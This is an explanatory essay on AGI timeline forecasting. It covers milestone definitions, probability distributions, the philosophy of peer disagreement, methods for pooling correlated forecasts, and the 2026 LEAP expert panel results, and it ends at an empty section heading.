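# Reasoning about AGI timelines when your estimate is longer than your peers'

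## What a timeline estimate says, and when two estimates really disagree

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies are trying to build one, and most specialists in the industry think it is possible, but they disagree about when it will happen. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some related event, will arrive. A researcher who expects AGI in three years will choose different projects from one who expects it in fifteen, and a government's choices should also depend on its timeline.

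Timeline estimates differ very widely. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, compared two views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years. Economists such as William Nordhaus thought more than a century might remain.

Someone between these poles might expect AGI in the late 2030s while her colleagues expect it before 2030. They are her peers if they seem as well informed as she is and as good at judging the question. Whether she should move towards their estimate depends first on what each side is predicting, because two dates ten years apart can describe different events, or different points on nearly the same probability distribution.

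### Which event

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI describes it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a far more exact bar. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even then, the panel forecasts the year in which most of its own members will agree that such a system exists, which is slightly different from forecasting when it will exist.

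In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan around it from the valley, but once they are in the haze they will argue about which step took them inside. Some people think current systems should already count as AGI, as a piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026.

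Partly for this reason, many forecasters prefer narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, almost entirely avoids the word AGI in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The table lists the model's milestones alongside others in common use.

| Milestone | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks; thresholds vary |
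| Full automation of remote work | AI could do all, or in some versions 99%, of the jobs that people can do remotely |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all of AI research and development; roughly, a lab would rather keep only its AI researchers than only a team of the best human ones |
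| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world on a stated scale, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress |
| Growth above 5% a year | US or world output grows faster than 5% for a couple of years in a row |

The rows can be years apart. SAR concerns a single occupation, and how soon broader abilities follow depends on how well AI researchers can improve AI without more computing power. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's model, AI far beyond the best humans arrives months after SAR. In others, the acceleration dies down until more chips are available.

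Wording alone can change an estimate by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. These estimates seem inconsistent, since an occupation is made of tasks, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, finds no clear reason for the difference. So before our late-2030s forecaster defends her date, she needs to know which definition in the table her colleagues are using.

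### Mode, median, interval and hazard

Even once the event is defined, a single year leaves out most of an estimate. The full estimate is a probability distribution, which gives some probability to each year and the remainder to "much later" or "never". The mode is the most likely single year. The median is the year by which the probability that the event has happened reaches one half. An 80% interval has 10% of the probability before it and 10% after it.

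A forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of short timelines, shows how far apart these can be. As Ord reports it, Kokotajlo's curve for TED-AI in early 2026 peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. In December 2025, Kokotajlo himself gave a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050, a slightly thinner tail than the one Ord describes. The curve is now out of date because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the group's TED-AI medians forward by about a year and a half, and they have moved a little since.

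This lopsided shape is typical because AI cannot arrive before today but can always take longer. The long right tail puts the median later than the peak, so one person can say "2028", "2030" and "perhaps after 2050" without contradiction. Ord thinks this explains a fair amount of the public disagreement. People who worry about AI say it could transform the world within a few years, and more conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true under Ord's own distribution for transformative AI, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

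A distribution also implies a yearly hazard, meaning the chance that the event comes in a given year if it has not come already. Suppose someone puts the hazard at a constant 5%. The chance of still having no AGI after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5.

Counting from December 2026, the median falls in the middle of 2040. If five years pass without AGI, only the starting point has changed, so the median is again 13.5 years away, now in 2045. She has held the same opinion throughout, though her colleagues may suspect her of pushing the date back to avoid being wrong. The most likely single year for AGI, on her view, is always the next one, and her 80% interval runs from about two to about 45 years away.

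Few people think the hazard is constant, and Kokotajlo's curve implies one that rises and then falls. Ord divides the curve by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Dividing each share by the probability still left when the term begins, and spreading the result over the term's years, gives a hazard of roughly 10% a year until January 2029, then 15%, then 10% again. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a reason to expect such a fall. Companies probably cannot keep scaling up training at the recent pace much beyond 2030, because a trillion-dollar computing cluster is close to the limit of what the US economy could sustain. Anyone who accepts that argument and reaches the early 2030s without AGI should move their median later by more than the time that has passed.

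It is also more useful to compare our forecaster with her colleagues by their hazards. If the hazard is constant, a median of mid-2038 implies about 6% a year, and a median of the end of 2029 implies about 21%. One year without AGI would do little to settle the disagreement, since she gave that outcome a 94% chance and they gave it 79%.

### What AI can do, and what happens afterwards

Some milestones describe an ability and others describe its effects. The difference came up when Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett recorded a podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running, Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett said 10 to 15. Barnett's median for growth of 30% a year was 20 years or slightly more, although he expected the abilities needed for it within 10 to 15.

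Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that even AI as good as humans at everything would produce such growth. If we take 75% and assume that the growth cannot happen without the ability, the growth reaches a probability of one half only when the ability reaches two thirds. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the median is 13.5 years for the ability and 21.4 for the growth, even before allowing any time for the economy to respond.

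Others expect a still smaller economic effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario for 2030 in which AI outperforms all software engineers, works at the level of highly competent chief executives and runs robots that are faster and more reliable than people. The median economist expected changes comparable to some of the most productive periods in recent US history. Experts in the study put growth at around 4% a year, below the 5% line. By contrast, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect only about 3.35 years between AGI and a 25% jump in world output, in *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*. Ord also adds a lag of between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, for a brilliant system to gain the experience that senior work requires.

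Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasts for years, suspects that most of the real disagreement is now about the length of this interval. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she argues that many people who are relaxed about the risks expect AGI very soon but a transformed world only after a very long time. She also thinks that those who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it. If she is right, a colleague's "2028" and our forecaster's "2038" may be compatible, with 2028 as the date the system arrives and 2038 as the date the world looks different because of it.

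### Estimates that already contain other people's

A person's timeline estimate can be her independent impression, which is what she would say if she ignored what everyone else believes. It can also be her all-things-considered estimate, in which she treats their views as evidence too.

For example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates how quickly AI's boost to software engineers is growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggested that the boost doubles about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months instead because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, two researchers he respects, had the sense that the growth was slower. The 3.5-month figure is close to an independent impression, while the five-month figure partly reflects deference.

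Forecasters also use the phrase "all things considered" more loosely, so it helps to ask which adjustments an estimate includes. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, run with Lifland's own settings, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland's all-things-considered median was mid-2032. Most of that adjustment came from his worry about unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, neither of which involves deferring to peers.

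Keeping the two apart helps prevent double counting. If five colleagues all say 2029, one of them may have done the reasoning while the other four followed. A participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits that for several years their views on timelines were very influenced by whoever they had spoken to last. This is common, and an estimate formed that way adds almost no information to a poll. Our forecaster can also double count. If her own reasons point to 2042 and she has already moved to 2038 out of respect for her colleagues' views, hearing them repeat those views is no reason to move her estimate earlier again.

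### Longer than whom?

Her estimate is "long" only relative to a particular group of people. Erdil observed that his median, about 20 years to the full automation of remote work, was aggressive by most people's standards, but he was the most conservative person at Epoch AI. Barnett thought he was at or near the aggressive end there, yet he still expected slower progress than Amodei did. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, so someone who says 2038 would count as bullish among them.

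The opinions she hears are also not a fair sample. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people are more likely to repeat a guess that AGI is shockingly near than a guess of some date in the next century, and that social networks filter what anyone hears. Opinion can also shift quickly. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent late 2025 preparing a video on why timelines were getting longer. By the time it came out, as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a new generation of coding agents had moved opinion back toward shorter timelines. Someone who kept the same estimate that winter could have gone from having a typical timeline to having a longer one than their peers in about two months.

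The labels have also shifted over a longer span. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, in April 2025 that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines argued that very advanced AI might come in as little as 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30. She recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a chance of just over 10% that such AI would arrive by 2036. By the standard of 2020, then, the late 2030s was a short timeline. A reader of *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a forum page that carried the essay's opening, objected that Toner's account holds only in tech circles. The reader said that someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed. The reader allowed that the physicists might not know the latest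 models, but added that tech circles do not know the latest physics. Even so, Toner's observation holds for people who follow AI closely, and those are the peers our forecaster has to reckon with.

### Checking whether a gap is real

The obvious way to check whether two estimates disagree is to compare them on the same milestone and the same statistic. Sometimes a gap remains. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all gave medians for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and their answers were 4, 13 and 40 years. Different definitions can't explain that gap, although Ord notes that the three curves had the same general shape and overlapped a good deal. It is less clear how much Ord's median of 2038 and Kokotajlo's of 2030 disagree. Ord's milestone includes a doubling of scientific and technological progress and Kokotajlo's does not, so some unknown part of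 the eight-year gap comes from the different definitions.

People more easily forget to ask whether an estimate allows for deliberate slowdowns. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments holding AI back. Its written materials implied that they did, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed no such slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now state that their forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Ord, however, lists "forecasting 'could' instead of 'will'" among the common mistakes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Someone may accept 2030 as the feasible date for AGI and still expect it in 2035 because she thinks politics will delay it by five years, and her colleagues' technical arguments don't bear on that delay.

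Our forecaster can deal with all of this by asking her colleagues and herself how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks if nobody slows development on purpose. If she writes down 20% and they write down 60%, they disagree.

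## What the theory of disagreement says about differing from peers

Our forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2030, her colleagues give it 60%, and they have checked that they mean the same event. Since the 1970s, philosophers and economists have studied how far someone in her position should move toward her peers' estimate, mostly with examples about coins, horse races and restaurant bills. They disagree about how far she should move, and some think she may reasonably keep her estimate unchanged.

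### Why a colleague's number is evidence

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is someone's probability before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is their probability afterwards. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can reach this state by telling each other their posteriors, without sharing any of their evidence.

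Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people treat every possible bias as equally likely, and each makes one private toss. The one who sees heads gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they exchange these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. They end up at the average only because their evidence was balanced. If both had seen heads, both would have started at 2/3, and exchanging probabilities would have moved them to 3/4.

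Now suppose that each person may toss several times and neither knows how often the other has tossed. Three heads in four tosses give a posterior of 2/3, exactly as one head in one toss does, so a colleague's report of 2/3 doesn't show how much evidence they have. Aumann accepted that each person might then give more weight to their own tosses, and that they might still disagree after one exchange. But the revised numbers carry new information, and the theorem implies that they will end up equal if the two people keep exchanging them. Our forecaster is usually at the start of this process. She hears "60%" and doesn't know how much evidence is behind it.

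Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, the world is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D, and some event happens only in A and D. The true state is A. Ruth can tell A and B apart from C and D, but can't narrow it down further, so she gives the event a probability of 1/2. Tom can tell only that the state isn't D, so he gives it 1/3. Each can deduce the other's estimate, yet they differ. They come to agree once they announce their estimates. Tom says 1/3, which rules out D for both of them. If the state were C, Ruth would now know it and drop to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Tom rules out C and raises his estimate to 1/2.

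Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who drew the general lesson that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". The theorem implies that our forecaster and her colleagues would agree if they reasoned perfectly, shared a starting point, trusted each other and had talked it all through. If they still disagree, at least one of those conditions has failed, but the theorem doesn't show which one or who should change their estimate.

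Real people do not meet the theorem's conditions. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem does not state. Two of these are that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share, and that they have common knowledge that each of them updates on it in the standard Bayesian way.

The most damaging objection is to the assumption of a shared prior. Two people may disagree before either looks at an AI model, because one starts from how slowly past technologies changed the economy and the other from the growth of computing power. Aumann reports the game theorist John Harsanyi's reply that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any disagreement must come from differences in their information. Aumann admitted that people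 who respect each other do disagree heartily and that this might count against Harsanyi, but he did not think it conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic biases, such as ignoring unpleasant facts. The gap between our forecaster and her peers could come from different evidence, different starting points or somebody's bias, and she has to find out which.

### Giving a peer equal weight

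Philosophers usually start with two people who already share their evidence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argued that you should then give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. He counts someone as a peer if, before thinking the issue through, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

Elga argues from the example of a horse race. You and an equally good judge watch the finish, and you think Horse A won while she thinks Horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. Then after a hundred such disagreements, you could estimate that you were right about seventy times and conclude that you are the better judge, without checking any of the results. Elga calls this absurd and infers that you should have been 50% confident in each case.

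Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives an example closer to AI forecasting. Two meteorologists have the same training, data and track record, but one arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. If asked that morning who would more likely be wrong in such a case, both would have said they were equally likely to be. Each now finds their own reasoning convincing, but each knew in advance that they would. Christensen concludes that you should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute, which rules out "The data support 55%, so she must have slipped."

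Our forecaster might put more weight on economic history and her colleagues more on capability trends. Christensen's argument suggests that if she thinks their weighting is as reasonable as hers, she should move towards their estimate. Christensen imagines two doctors who disagree, 65% to 35%, about which of two theories explains a patient's illness, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. The first doctor's theory calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks that doctor can't admit that the colleague's view has just as much support and then order the treatment anyway. The doctor should move towards the colleague's weighting if it is as good, and otherwise say that it is worse.

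Under this view, you can still dismiss some answers. If a friend calculates that your share of a restaurant bill is $450, and the whole bill is less than that, Christensen would let you keep your own figure of $43. You have made a common-sense check that is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently hasn't. You could dismiss a colleague's forecast on similar grounds if it required more chips than the world could make by 2030.

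Critics of equal weight complain that it makes people spineless. Clever, informed people disagree about almost everything interesting, so anyone who followed the rule would have to suspend judgement about almost everything. Elga replies that real peers are rarer than they look. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they have already disagreed about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment. Ann thinks Beth got most of those questions wrong, so even before considering abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Beth therefore isn't Ann's peer on this issue, however clever Beth is. Elga adds that his view still demands much more deference than most people show.

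Unlike Ann, our forecaster can check her colleagues' judgment before using this reply to stop treating them as peers. They probably also disagree with her about whether benchmark scores predict useful work and how much AI can speed up its own development, but many of these related questions get answers within a year or two. If her colleagues predicted recent progress better than she did, it would be perverse to trust them less because of their views on progress.

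The equal weight rule also applies to itself because, as Weatherson points out, it is a philosophical position like any other. Equally able philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it has some reason to hold it less firmly.

### Keeping the original evidence in the sum

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects equal weight because it makes the original evidence irrelevant once peers know each other's estimates. Suppose two people study the same evidence for a claim, one gives the claim a probability of 80% and the other 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly should move as far as the person who misread it.

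His next case is more troubling for groups of like-minded forecasters. The evidence supports 30%, but two people misjudge it, one saying 70% and the other 90%. They meet and average their estimates to 80%. Under equal weight, this is now the reasonable estimate for both, although neither had good grounds for a high number before they met. Three forecasters who favour 2029, or three sceptics, can confirm one another's estimates in the same way.

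Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which a reasonable estimate depends on both the original evidence and what other people's reactions suggest about it. He calls these reactions higher-order evidence. Suppose a mathematician shows a correct proof of a famous conjecture to several colleagues, and each independently rejects it. She should become less sure, even though she is right, because she knows she can make mistakes and the rejections are evidence that she made one. Kelly gives no general rule for weighing the two kinds of evidence. As more peers reach their views independently, their opinions count for more, and with enough of them the original evidence hardly matters.

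Kelly can also answer the horse-race argument. Elga's absurd result came from a fixed policy of being 70% confident that you are right in every disagreement, and the total evidence view has no such policy. Whether you should suspect your colleague or yourself depends on the evidence in each disagreement.

One objection is that forecasters can't tell from the inside whether they have read the trends correctly, because one who has misread them feels just as sure and will cite Kelly to justify keeping her estimate. Kelly answers that two forecasters can be equally confident without being equally justified. Someone who believes a thing because she recognises that the evidence supports it is better justified in thinking she has read the evidence correctly than someone who only seems to recognise it. This answer is persuasive for a proof, which a mathematician can check line by line. It is much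 weaker for AI timelines, where the evidence is ambiguous and the answer may be years away, so a forecaster should usually give her colleagues' reactions more weight than the mathematician needs to.

On Kelly's view, it is still useful for her to ask her colleagues for their reasons. He compares the equal weight view to treating two people as thermometers with different readings, but with people you can usually examine the reasoning behind their estimates. If her colleagues' 60% depends on a result she has never seen, she should move her estimate further toward theirs than if it depends on a graph she examined last month and found unconvincing.

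### Turning a compromise into a number

Neither philosophical view includes a formula, and Elga denies that equal weight always means averaging. Forecasters who want a number can start with two simple rules.

The first is the ordinary average of the probabilities. For 20% and 60% this gives 40%.

The other is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 60% becomes 1.5. With two people, multiply the odds and take the square root (with *n* people, take the *n*th root):

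√(0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.61, and 0.61 / 1.61 ≈ 38%.

The rules nearly agree here, but their results diverge when someone is close to certain. If our forecaster had said 1%, the average with 60% would be about 31%, while the geometric mean of odds would give 11%. The odds rule gives more weight than averaging does to how much stronger a claim 1% is than 20%. Whether that is good depends on whether she has good reason to be that confident.

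The order of averaging and updating can also matter. Suppose a new result appears that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. If the two sides average first and then update, they get 67%. If they update separately and then average, they get 62%. The odds rule gives 65% in either order. Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* raises a problem of this kind against Elga's framework, since it seems odd that a reasonable estimate should depend on whether you read the news before or after comparing estimates with a colleague.

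Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the estimates, as when both people saw heads. A commenter on a forum post by Sam Clarke, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), suggests multiplying your odds by the other person's. One colleague at 60% would then move our forecaster only from 20% to 27%, but five would move her to 65%, higher than anyone's own estimate. Multiplying makes sense if every colleague started from 50% and has separate evidence. AI forecasters mostly look at the same models and graphs, so multiplying would count that evidence many times.

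With five colleagues at 60%, the ordinary average of all six estimates is

(0.20 + 5 × 0.60) / 6 ≈ 53%,

and the odds rule also gives 53%. This assumes that the five err independently. Treat each estimate as the truth plus an error, where all the errors have the same variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* such estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting these equal shows how many independent opinions the group is worth:

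*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.8, five colleagues count as 5/4.2, or about 1.19 people. The average becomes (0.20 + 1.19 × 0.60) / 2.19, which is 42%, and the odds rule gives 40%. The table repeats the averaging calculation for other correlations and for a larger group.

| Correlation between colleagues' errors | Five colleagues count as | Pooled estimate | Fifty colleagues count as | Pooled estimate |
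|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 53% | 50 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 49% | 4.6 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 45% | 2.0 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 42% | 1.2 | 42% |

If the errors of a group's members have correlation ρ, the group counts for at most 1/ρ independent people, however large it is. At ρ = 0.8, a whole conference counts for at most 1.25 people. Once a forecaster has heard from a few members of a tightly knit group, hearing from the rest should barely change her estimate.

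The sum treats her errors as unrelated to her colleagues', an assumption that people with unusual views will be inclined to overlook. If she reads the same papers and follows the same people, her errors may correlate with her colleagues' as strongly as theirs do with each other. All six estimates then deserve equal weight and the average goes back to 53%, though she should trust it less than an average of six independent views. She can discount her colleagues as a group only if her errors are less correlated with theirs than theirs are with each other.

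### How independent AI forecasters are

Choosing ρ is the hard part. Clarke suspected that few of the people who report timelines have formed their own view, and that everything people know about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. If so, groups of friends may converge on a date without good reason.

Clarke's post also asked readers to fill in a survey about whom they deferred to, and 91 users of two online forums did so in October 2022. They named their own reasoning and Ajeya Cotra's each at least twice as often as anyone else's. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk, came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views seemed to depend on similar assumptions. The sample was small and self-selected, and the forecasts people copy have changed since. The survey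 probably also overstates respondents' independence, because people like to say they think for themselves.

Copying can be hard to notice. A commenter on Clarke's post describes hearing that AI is some number of years away for various technical reasons. You may think you are responding to the reasons when you are mostly deferring to the speaker. The reasons you hear are also selected, since the speaker may not mention the counterarguments and you may have sought out someone with exciting views. Forecasters' estimates can be correlated even without copying. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are bound to respond to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement is only one piece of evidence.

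When people repeat an opinion they got from someone else, they don't add independent opinions, but that doesn't make the original opinion wrong. Another commenter recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people said that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When pressed, they cited smart people they trusted, who had in turn heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Those dozen people counted as roughly one opinion, but Hassabis was a good person to ask, and AI passed the threshold about a year later.

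Selection is a separate problem. People who think AGI is close are more likely to take jobs in AI safety or at a leading AI company, and people who think it is far off tend to work on something else. These workplaces would therefore be full of people with short timelines whether or not short timelines were correct. Kelly compares another person's belief to litmus paper, whose turning red is evidence of acid only because it doesn't turn red in other liquids. Our forecaster would have heard short timelines from her peers in either case, so their opinions should change her estimate very little.

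The same process can exclude whole disciplines from the discussion. One of Clarke's commenters lists cognitive science, electrical engineering and the history of technology among the fields that people in AI safety tend to overlook. The commenter also describes "anti-deference", in which a group has learned not to take a critic seriously and so becomes more confident when he disagrees. For example, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning can lead to AGI, the group becomes more confident that AGI is near.

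Incentives can also push people towards earlier dates. Employees of AI companies may own shares whose value depends on AGI arriving soon, and safety organisations can raise money more easily for an urgent problem. Other pressures push towards later dates. A civil servant or a professor may worry about sounding like a crank. In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, the public may dismiss whoever named it, along with their wider community. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people took the *AI 2027* scenario for a firm prediction. A cautious person might therefore add a few years to the estimate she gives publicly. It isn't obvious which set of pressures is stronger.

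### When it is fair to discount a colleague

Our forecaster can now explain her colleagues' 60% without supposing that they know anything she doesn't. She can say that they joined the field because they were already convinced, that they copy each other, and that they own shares. Christensen's principle allows these explanations because none of them relies on her argument for a later date. But she has to explain her own 20% the same way.

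She may have spent years on a doctorate or a book that will matter only if AGI is slow to arrive. She may enjoy being the sensible person in the room, or find an earlier date too frightening to take seriously. Her friends outside AI may reward her scepticism as reliably as her colleagues' friends reward urgency. If similar biases act on both sides, they are a reason for everyone to be less confident, and they don't favour her date over anyone else's.

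Our forecaster can fairly discount a peer's estimate if the source of error affects only the peer and she would have applied the same discount before hearing the estimate. Elga's example is a friend who can't think straight in hot weather, when you can. If you would have been 80% confident in advance that your friend would be the one at fault in a disagreement on a hot day, you may be 80% confident when one arises. Similarly, before hearing estimates from employees of AI companies, our forecaster could write down how much she will discount them. She should then treat an employee who says 2045 as especially credible, because that person is speaking against their own interest. If she instead credits the 2045 employee with insider knowledge and dismisses the 2029 employee as biased, she is favoring the one who agrees with her.

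Selection and copying need more careful treatment than bias does. They justify counting fifty colleagues as two or three opinions, but not as zero, because someone originally formed the view by looking at the evidence, and that person may have looked harder than she did.

### Whether disagreement calls for a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should respond to this disagreement by holding a broad distribution rather than trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct. Too many smart and informed people disagree for a narrow range of years to be reasonable. Someone with a narrow range must think a peer is very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although between two peers that happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, so no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb. Many of them already have broad distributions.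 In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

He suggests that one could do a lot worse than mix the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which means averaging the probabilities they give to each year. Our forecaster can mix her forecast with her colleagues' in the same way. With the constant hazards used earlier, about 6% a year for her and 21% for them, an equal mixture has its median in mid-2032, well before the halfway point between the two medians. Its 80% interval runs from about nine months to 27 years. Her colleagues' interval ends after about ten years, so mixing makes them much less certain. Hers already stretched to 38 years, and the main change for her is that the early years become more likely.

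Making a distribution broad settles very little. One that runs from next year to the end of the century could put either 10% or 50% of its probability before 2030. A spread of opinion isn't always informative either. If someone who has never studied AI says 2200, the range gets wider but nobody has learned anything. On Kelly's view, how much a dissenting expert should widen the distribution depends on how good the expert's reasons are and how many of the other dissenters got their views from the same source.

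Ord accepts part of this. He warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle you to believe whichever credible date you like, and compares someone who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. This is good advice for planning, but it assumes the probability is already known. Our forecaster and her colleagues could all follow it and still differ by 40 percentage points on the chance of AGI by 2030.

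## What surveys and forecasting panels say the consensus is

Experts in large surveys have put AGI around the middle of the century. Participants in prediction markets have put it near 2030, and some leaders of AI labs now expect it within two or three years. Before our forecaster worries about departing from the consensus, she needs to know which group's consensus she means and what that group was forecasting.

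### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most careful recent survey of expert opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 from policy organisations and think tanks, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters, named for their accuracy in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

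Most LEAP questions concern something measurable, such as a benchmark score, so the institute can later check who forecast well. AGI is harder to check because people will argue over whether it has arrived, so the institute lets the panel decide. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when they will agree, if they ever do.

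The institute used the strict definition given earlier. It requires a commercially available system that can, at a limited cost, beat the 2025 performance of 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

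Quoting "2050" without the condition makes the experts' timelines sound shorter than they are. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. This is a rough estimate because it treats the median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them all.

The definition also pushes the date back. AGI would be delayed if AI still fell short in a single occupation, and a system a company kept for its own use wouldn't count. Once a system did qualify, most of the panel would still have to notice and agree that it had. Someone who expects AI to outperform the best people in most professions by 2035 could answer 2050 without contradicting herself.

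The institute has no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare with 2050, but it did repeat a question from the first wave about what level AI will reach in 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 participants who answered both times, the average forecast rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than that, and 11% moved down. The scale is coarse and measures influence rather than ability, so dates for AGI may have moved more than these averages suggest.

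The superforecasters moved more than the experts, although they had been the more cautious group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey wave from late 2025, found that experts tended to expect more progress when the two groups differed. By the following spring, superforecasters predicted an earlier date for AGI than experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

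Wave 8 is already old for this subject, and nobody knows what date the LEAP experts would give now. The panelists expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The wave also closed six months before the November 2026 findings about how much AI is speeding up AI research. That month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

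### When a panel forecasts its own opinion

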